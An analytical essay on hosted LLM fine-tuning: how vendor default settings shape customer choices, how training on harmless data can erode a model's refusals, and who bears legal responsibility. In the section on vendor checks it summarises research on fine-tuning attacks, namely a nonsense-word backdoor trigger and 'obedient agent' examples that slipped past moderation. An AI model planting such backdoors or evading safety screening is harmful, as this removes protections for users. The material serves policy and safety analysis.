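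Fine-tuning customers could undo a default in similar ways. Suppose a vendor halved its default learning rate to keep models refusing harmful requests. Some customers would find that their models had learned too little, and would add epochs or raise the learning-rate multiplier until the task score recovered. Others would never deploy the model. The share of customers who keep the default on their first job could therefore greatly overstate its effect on models in use.

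### The effort of finding a better value

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Changing takes effort, the default looks like advice, and people judge gains and losses relative to it. To test these reasons, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how strongly each one applied in each study they analyzed. Defaults had larger effects when they looked more like advice or when people would see them as the status quo. The effort of switching made no measurable difference.

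This evidence is fairly rough, because the raters worked from descriptions of the studies rather than from participants' reports. Few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, though the difficulty can vary a lot in real policies. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

Defaults can affect what people choose even when switching is easy. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment on organ donation, people could switch with a click, but making non-donation the default still roughly halved the number of donors. Replacing "auto" with a number in a fine-tuning service also takes seconds, but most of the effort goes into finding a number that works better.

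Suppose a run costs €500, as it did for the ophthalmology researchers, and a customer is considering five more runs with other settings, for a total of €2,500. If the customer sees a one-in-four chance of finding an improvement, the improvement must be worth more than €10,000 to justify the search. A customer who also wants to protect refusals must pay to test each model on harmful requests.

If people keep defaults mainly because of this kind of effort, customers would probably change settings more often when training gets cheaper or their files are small.

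### The default as advice

Madrian and Shea thought inertia only partly explained why employees kept the default. Employees also seemed to treat it as investment advice, although an employer who picks a contribution rate may not intend it as advice. Fine-tuning vendors generally do, since most tell customers to start with the defaults. Following that advice is reasonable, because the vendor has seen far more training runs than the customer.

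Customers may read more advice into a default setting than the vendor gave, as a study that sorted software problem reports seems to have done with OpenAI's automatic values. A customer could just as easily assume that a recommended learning rate won't weaken a model's refusals, when the vendor may have checked only the accuracy of the model's answers.

Defaults also have less effect on people who distrust the motives of whoever set them, according to an experiment cited by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Customers generally pay for each epoch, so a suspicious customer might wonder whether a long default run serves the vendor's interests. Learning rate doesn't change the price of a run, so customers have one less reason to question its default.

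Vendors can probably explain a default without weakening it much. *Emotion Beyond Bias* cites research in which nudges worked about as well when people knew about them, though it mattered whether people already wanted the option. If a vendor said it had chosen a lower learning rate to preserve refusals, most customers would probably still keep that rate, provided their models learned the task.

### The default as a reference point

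People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If they think of the default as something they already have, giving it up feels like a loss, and the alternative has to be clearly better to make up for it.

Attachment to the default probably explains little about a customer's first fine-tuning job. A field marked "auto" doesn't contain a number to get attached to. In their instructions to raters, Jachimowicz and colleagues suggested that people feel more attached to a default when it has been part of their lives for a while and when they have little experience with the choice. A new customer may well lack experience, but hasn't had time to get used to the setting.

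After the first run, the customer has a working model with a known score and will compare later models with it. The safest settings that Kim and colleagues found also lowered scores on harmless prompts, so a customer who tested only harmless prompts would see only a loss. Loss aversion would then favour the first model and the default settings that produced it, even if the customer didn't particularly like those settings.

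### Experts with the wrong feedback

Defaults might affect fine-tuning customers less than they affect employees choosing pensions, because the customers probably know more about software than the average employee knows about pensions. Jachimowicz and colleagues compared the studies they reviewed by subject, country and several other features, but not by participants' expertise, so their results don't show whether expertise weakens default effects.

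Doctors are a better comparison for fine-tuning customers than savers are. Hospital software often offers doctors an order set, a ready-made list of tests and drugs for a common condition with some boxes already ticked. They can untick a box in a second, and they know what the drugs do. But a doctor can also compare a preset dose with the usual range, while a customer who sees a learning-rate multiplier of 1 has no similar way to check it, however much they know about training.

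Experts still have to pay for extra training runs, and Gole and Miranskyy cited cost as their reason for not searching for better settings on OpenAI's service.

Whether customers change a default probably depends more on what they can observe than on how much they know. Savers see contributions leave their pay, and many adjust them. Fine-tuning customers mostly see task accuracy, so they will tend to correct a default that lowers it. Unless they also test refusals, a default that only weakens refusals will pass every test they run, and more diligent testing will only make them more confident in it.

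The same reasoning suggests that a vendor could make its defaults considerably safer before customers began to undo them. In Britain, the minimum default pension contribution rose from 2% of income to 5% and then 8%, and Choi and colleagues note that opt-outs did not rise significantly. This is not a pure test of inertia, because people who opted out also lost a growing employer contribution, but it shows that a default can change substantially without making many more people opt out.

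When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate for GPT-4o, for example, the model became much less misaligned and lost so little skill at its task that a customer would have had little reason to raise the rate again. Customers whose task needs a larger change to the model would probably go back to a higher rate, which is right for them if they then check the model's refusals.

### Defaults as policy, and settings nobody can change

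The legal scholars Rajiv Shah and Jay Kesan argue that software defaults act as policy. A default works much like a rule for everyone who leaves it unchanged, even though each user remains free to choose. This describes hosted fine-tuning fairly well. A vendor that changes its rule for automatic epochs changes the training of every later customer who leaves the field blank, and those customers don't have to agree to the change or even know about it. Who is responsible for the results is a separate, largely legal question.

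Calling a default "policy" makes most sense when people keep it because it is the default and its value affects something important. The learning rate probably meets both conditions. When customers keep a default they would have chosen anyway, as most people in the online experiment would have chosen organ donation, counting how many keep it greatly overstates its influence.

The behavioural research stops being useful when a setting is hidden, because no amount of effort lets customers change a value they can't reach. If OpenAI applies a KL penalty in reinforcement fine-tuning, every customer trains with it, regardless of their expertise or their trust in OpenAI. Inertia and loss aversion aren't needed to explain why they all keep it, since the vendor has made the decision for them. A customer who disagrees can only go to another service.

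A learning-rate multiplier has a default value that customers can change, but it scales a base rate that the vendor sets and does not publish. A study of default effects would count a customer who chose a multiplier of 0.5 after careful tests as having opted out of the default, even though the vendor still controls the base rate.

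## Who is responsible for the behaviour of the tuned model

Suppose a tutoring company wants a chatbot that explains homework in a friendly style. It uploads 2,000 good answers to school questions, leaves every training setting at its default, and checks that the tuned model explains fractions well. Nobody at the company tests how the model responds to harmful requests. A month after launch, a 15-year-old pupil asks how to make a dangerous chemical mixture at home. The original model would have refused, but the tuned one gives instructions, and the mixture injures the pupil.

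Experiments show that a model can lose refusals this way when the training data is harmless, although another harmless file might have done no damage. Qi and colleagues use nearly the same example, an educational chatbot for high-school students, to warn customers against relying too heavily on the original model's safety. Neither the company nor the vendor wanted this result. Public law determines what they owe the pupil, and their contract determines how they divide the cost.

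### How the contracts divide the risk

Under a 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer is solely responsible for its use of the model's outputs and for judging whether they suit its purpose. Testing the chatbot was therefore the tutoring company's job. Customers also indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications, so if the pupil's family sues OpenAI over the chatbot, the tutoring company must cover OpenAI's costs.

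The company could try to recover its own losses from OpenAI, but the agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a company that had spent $3,000 could recover at most that amount. The limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so the company could owe an unlimited amount for a claim against OpenAI. It also doesn't apply to gross negligence, which the company's lawyer would probably argue first, using the evidence that OpenAI had known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. ConductAtlas' page tracking the contract, *OpenAI Business Terms*, dates the version in force to January 1, 2026, and describes the same twelve-month limit.

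OpenAI also warrants that its services will materially match their documentation. A poor automatic choice probably wouldn't breach this warranty, because OpenAI describes "auto" only as a value that the platform chooses.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) state more bluntly that the company accepts no responsibility to customers for the creation of fine-tuned models. Customers must make sure that their data are appropriate and sufficient for the purpose, and must indemnify the company against claims arising from their fine-tuning. The company's liability to a customer is usually limited to a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater. These terms are easier to defend for Tinker than for a service where customers only upload data and wait, because Tinker's customers write their own training code.

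As of May 2026, AWS's service terms address fine-tuning directly, but only for claims about copyright and other intellectual property. AWS defends customers of its own models against such claims unless the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning. Under that exception, a customer whose model reproduced a textbook because of fine-tuning would lose the protection, even if AWS's default learning rate had made the model memorise too much.

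An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* excluded intellectual-property claims from its customer protection if they arose from fine-tuning "by any party other than us". In a hosted job, OpenAI's computers do the fine-tuning at the customer's request, so it was unclear whether the exclusion applied. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, instead exclude claims where the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files or didn't use OpenAI's relevant safety features. OpenAI doesn't present a lower learning rate as a safety feature, so a customer who leaves the learning-rate multiplier at 1 probably keeps the protection.

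In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services required customers to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour. Google warned in its cloud terms that year that generative AI could produce inaccurate or offensive output.

None of these clauses mentions learning rates, epochs or default settings, so they apply equally to a customer who chose a learning rate after twenty test runs and one who left the field blank. They also do not take away the pupil's right to sue either company.

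### What the vendor checks

A vendor can screen the training data before the run and test the model after it. Screening was weak in 2023. When Qi and colleagues tested 100 openly harmful training examples, OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 21% of the answers, and the screening built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service stopped none of them. Much better screening was already possible, since GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100. But no tool they tried flagged the ten "absolutely obedient agent" examples.

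Better screening wouldn't have helped the tutoring company. Its 2,000 answers were harmless, and a perfect filter would have let them through.

A test of the finished model is more likely to catch the problem. OpenAI's 13-category check blocks a model if too many answers in a category fail. A model that had lost most of its refusals would probably not reach the pupil, but one that had lost a tenth of them might. The company could then take the pass as proof of safety and skip its own tests, although OpenAI had tested only for a general minimum, not for suitability for teenagers.

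Attackers can also get around such a check. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when three nonsense words followed them. The model gave highly harmful answers to 63.3% of harmful requests with the words and 4.2% without them.

Other vendors promise less. AWS says Bedrock may use automated tools to detect abuse, and Thinking Machines Lab reserves the right to monitor customers' content but accepts no duty to do so. AWS also promises not to access or use a customer's tuned model except to provide the service or obey the law. Customers with confidential data will want that promise, but it means AWS can run a safety test only if testing counts as providing the service.

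### When a customer becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the training process and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

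Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a customer who modifies a general-purpose AI model can become the provider of the modified version. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

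The tutoring company used far less computation than that. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of text. Three passes through 2,000 answers of 500 tokens, on a model with 8 billion parameters, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Commission's indicative minimum for a general-purpose model is 10²³ operations, and a third of that is more than 200,000 times what the company used.

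The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how it affects a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2's share of highly harmful answers from 0.3% to 50% with five training steps on ten openly harmful examples. The European Commission set its compute threshold for a different reason, to spare small businesses from having to document someone else's model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Even a customer above it would mainly have to document the changes and the new training data.

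The tutoring company is therefore only the provider of its own AI system, the chatbot. A chatbot that only explains homework probably isn't high-risk, but one that graded pupils or decided admissions probably would be, and the company would then have heavier duties. Amendments known as the digital omnibus have postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as toys.

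The amendments did not postpone the duties of model providers, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are among them, and OpenAI will have shut down the tuned versions on its own platform by then. GPT-5, which Microsoft offers for reinforcement fine-tuning by invitation, came out five days after the cut-off and does not get the extra time.

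### Who modifies the model in a hosted job

All of this assumes that the customer modifies the model. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. The training remains part of the original model's lifecycle, and the one-third threshold applies only to other companies.

OpenAI, the original provider of GPT-4.1, trains the model on the tutoring company's file, but does so on the customer's behalf. The guidelines better fit simpler cases, where a customer downloads a model and trains it or a developer specialises its own model.

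If the fine-tuning job counts as the customer's modification, it falls below the threshold and does not make the customer a new provider. If it counts as OpenAI's, OpenAI's duty to keep its documentation up to date could cover the tuned version, including the settings that produced it. For a model with systemic risk, the duty to assess and reduce risks could also cover the tuned version. A provider might not have to test every customer's model, but it would find it hard to ignore how its default settings affect refusals across thousands of them.

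Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the modifier and the original provider may both have duties. This leaves out vendors such as Together AI when they train another company's open model, because they didn't develop the original and they modify it only at a customer's request. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

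### Product liability in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will matter more to the pupil's family. It applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A contract can't remove the right to compensation.

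A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users, and a company can easily foresee that teenagers will ask a homework chatbot about dangerous chemicals. The family would have a good argument that the chatbot was defective, since the model had refused such requests before the company tuned it.

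The tutoring company manufactures the chatbot, so it is the most obvious party to hold liable. But the tuned model is a component of the chatbot, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if the defect arose after they released the product, but not if it comes from software or a modification within their control. Control includes authorising someone else to make the change. A vendor that runs the training on its own servers, with a base learning rate that only it can set, very likely has that control.

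A component maker isn't liable for a defect that comes from the instructions of the company that made the finished product, so the vendor could reply that the training file was such an instruction. This argument works fairly well for the data but less well for the learning rate, because the tutoring company gave no instruction about it. A court would have to decide whether leaving the field blank amounts to asking the vendor to use its own judgment and, if so, who bears the risk of that judgment.

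If both companies are liable, the pupil can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. A court can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A lawsuit could therefore reveal the resolved values and the base rate even if the vendor has never published them.

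The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover lost business, so the tutoring company would have to rely on its contract to recover that loss from OpenAI. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI, leaving negligence claims to national law.

### The position in the United States

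The United States has no general equivalent of either EU measure. An injured pupil would mostly rely on state law, and courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product.

The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the app's design to go ahead. It also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged maker of a component, on the argument that Google had substantially participated in building its models into the app. The parties settled in early 2026, before a final ruling.

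Substantial participation in a product's design is a promising test of a vendor's responsibility in hosted fine-tuning. A vendor that retrains a model for a particular customer, using settings the vendor chose, participates more than one that supplies a component by selling access to a standard model. The fine-tuning vendor would answer that an automated service that treats every customer alike hardly takes part in designing a tutoring app.

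In many states, the family would also have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Such a design might use a lower default learning rate or add safety examples to the customer's data. In a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers 19.7% of the time after training on Alpaca with 500 safety examples added, compared with 31.8% without them. That was still well above the untuned model's share, so the extra examples would have reduced the risk without removing it.

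California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither company could therefore blame the model, but the law doesn't help a court decide which of them is responsible. The other law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, a category that would not include an injury from a homework chatbot.

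### The case against the customer

One reason to hold the tutoring company responsible is that only it knew the users would be teenagers. It also chose the 2,000 answers, decided that the model was ready and released it to those users. The vendor saw a file about fractions and photosynthesis, and could not tell whether the tuned model would be used in a classroom or only tested by an engineer.

The company could also have found the problem cheaply, without knowing anything about learning rates. Researchers have published lists of harmful requests, and putting a few hundred of them to the model would probably have cost a few dollars. The company would then have seen that the model had stopped refusing. Qi and colleagues, who documented the damage from harmless data, still say that an education company should invest as much in safety as the original model's developer did. That's a lot to ask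 of a small business, but it's reasonable to expect a basic test before launch.

The argument for holding the customer responsible also draws on evidence that training data usually matter more than settings. On this view, the vendor offers a default in good faith as a starting point, and the customer accepts the result by releasing the model. If customers could blame the default whenever they had skipped testing, careful companies would be paying for work that their competitors could safely avoid.

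### The case against the vendor

The company could test the model, but it couldn't do much about the cause. It couldn't see the base learning rate, and most vendors had advised it to leave the settings alone. Their descriptions of those settings didn't mention refusals. It seems unfair to tell customers not to change a setting and then hold them responsible for its effects.

The vendor has the knowledge and the means to prevent the harm. It can train the same file at several learning rates, test each model on harmful requests and compare the results. Economists of law often argue that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A vendor that corrects its default learning rate protects every customer who leaves that setting blank. Otherwise, thousands of customers would each have to discover the problem and guess how to fix it.

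A vendor also profits from customers' inexperience, because it sells fine-tuning to people who don't want to learn how training works. It can reasonably expect many of them not to know that training on a file of homework answers might weaken the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may break the legal link between the original developer and harm caused by the tuned model. That argument is weaker for hosted jobs, because the original developer often does the fine-tuning too.

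No single default is right for every customer. A poison-control centre may want a model that answers questions about toxic chemicals. A learning rate that preserves refusals with one training file may also destroy them with another. If vendors were held responsible for how every tuned model behaves, they would probably accept fewer customers and raise their prices.

### Dividing responsibility by setting

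On a third view, each party is responsible for what it controlled. The tutoring company is responsible for its data and for launching an untested model. The vendor is responsible for the base learning rate, which nobody else could see or change. They share responsibility for the number of epochs, because the vendor wrote the automatic rule that set it, but the company could have read the resolved value in the job record and rerun the job with fewer epochs.

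This view fits how hosted fine-tuning works better than the other two do, but it requires someone to find out which setting did the damage. An expert could train a second model on the company's file at half the learning rate, with enough extra epochs to learn the task, and test both models. If the refusals remained at the lower rate, the default contributed to the injury. If they disappeared at every workable rate, the data were the main cause. The expert would need several runs at each rate, because the random seed alone can change the result. Only the vendor can run this comparison on a closed model, so a court would have to order the vendor to cooperate.

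For the division of responsibility to be fair, the customer must have had both the power to choose the settings and the information to choose them well. Otherwise, a vendor could shift responsibility to the customer by deleting its default, making the learning rate a required field and offering no advice. The tutoring company would then formally control a number it didn't understand, and would probably copy one from a tutorial.

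With that condition, shared responsibility is the most convincing of the three views. The vendor should be responsible for how its default settings typically affect refusals when customers train on ordinary, harmless data, because the vendor can measure this effect in advance and customers can't prevent it. The customer should be responsible for releasing a model without testing it on the requests its users are likely to make.

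### Secure by default

There was a similar argument in computer security, where manufacturers for years shipped devices with the same password on every unit and told customers to change it. Many customers didn't, and attackers got into their devices. In 2023, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in countries including Britain, Germany and Australia called on software makers to sell products that are "secure by default", meaning that they resist common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge.

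The agencies object to "hardening guides", which list the settings that customers must change to make a product safe. They want makers to ship the safe configuration by default and write "loosening guides" that explain the risk of relaxing it. A fine-tuning vendor could do the same by choosing defaults that preserve a model's refusals when it is tuned on typical harmless data, and by warning customers who raise the learning rate. The tutoring company would then have got the safer run, because it changed none of the settings.

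The parallel with unique passwords is imperfect, because a unique password suits every customer and barely inconveniences legitimate users, while a cautious learning rate can make a model less helpful and won't suit every job. The principle therefore supports a cautious default with a documented way to loosen it, but it doesn't determine what the default learning rate should be.

CISA's guidance is voluntary. It encourages companies to publish figures on how many customers use important security features, but no fine-tuning vendor publishes similar figures on default settings. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will legally require many digital products to have a secure default configuration from December 2027, though it concerns protection against attackers, not whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

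### Remedies and what they would cost

The vendor could easily publish the resolved values of every run, including the base learning rate, because its servers already hold them. It would give up a little secrecy, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it published its formula. The tutoring company would gain little directly, since most people who write homework answers wouldn't know how to interpret a learning rate of 0.00002. Researchers could use the values to test the vendor's settings on open models, and a court could use them to work out what went wrong.

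Safety results at default settings would be more useful to the company. A vendor could train each base model on a few harmless datasets with every setting left blank, then publish the share of harmful requests that the model complied with before and after training. Four models, three datasets and five repetitions would require 60 runs. At €500 per run, which is what the ophthalmology researchers paid, the total would be €30,000 each time the defaults changed, a small amount for any of these vendors. The main weakness is that a vendor might adjust its defaults to do well only on the published datasets. Independent tests would guard against that, but Thinking Machines Lab's terms forbid customers from using the service for benchmarking.

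Vendors could also announce when they change a default. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI promises notice only of updates that materially reduce what the service can do, which might not include a higher base learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab can change its service at any time without notice. If vendors gave each set of defaults a version number and kept the previous version available for some months, a customer who retrains regularly could tell whether new data or new settings had caused a loss of refusals. Vendors would have to maintain two versions for a while, and should be free to withdraw one immediately if it proved dangerous.

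These measures rely on the vendor's word. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check it without revealing the model's weights. The method divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. During training, the vendor saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer a short cryptographic fingerprint of them, so the vendor can't alter the record later. The customer then picks some blocks at random, and a protected area of a processor, which even the vendor can't tamper with, repeats their calculations and reports whether the results match.

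Checking a sample is enough to catch most cheating. If the vendor had used the wrong learning rate throughout, checking nearly any block would reveal it, as long as the difference exceeded ordinary rounding error. If only 1% of the blocks were wrong, 100 random checks would find at least one of them about 63% of the time, and 300 checks about 95%. Jin and colleagues report that recording the evidence slows training only slightly. Full mathematical proofs take far more computation. With one earlier system, they could add up to 15 minutes to the time a 13-billion-parameter model takes to produce a single token.

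The method assumes that the customer specified the hyperparameters. The tutoring company specified none, so it would have nothing to compare the run against unless the vendor committed to the resolved values before training began. A vendor that wanted to keep its base learning rate secret could commit to a fingerprint of it instead. Customers could then confirm that this month's rate matched last month's without learning what it was, but they would still need the safety results to know whether it was a good one.
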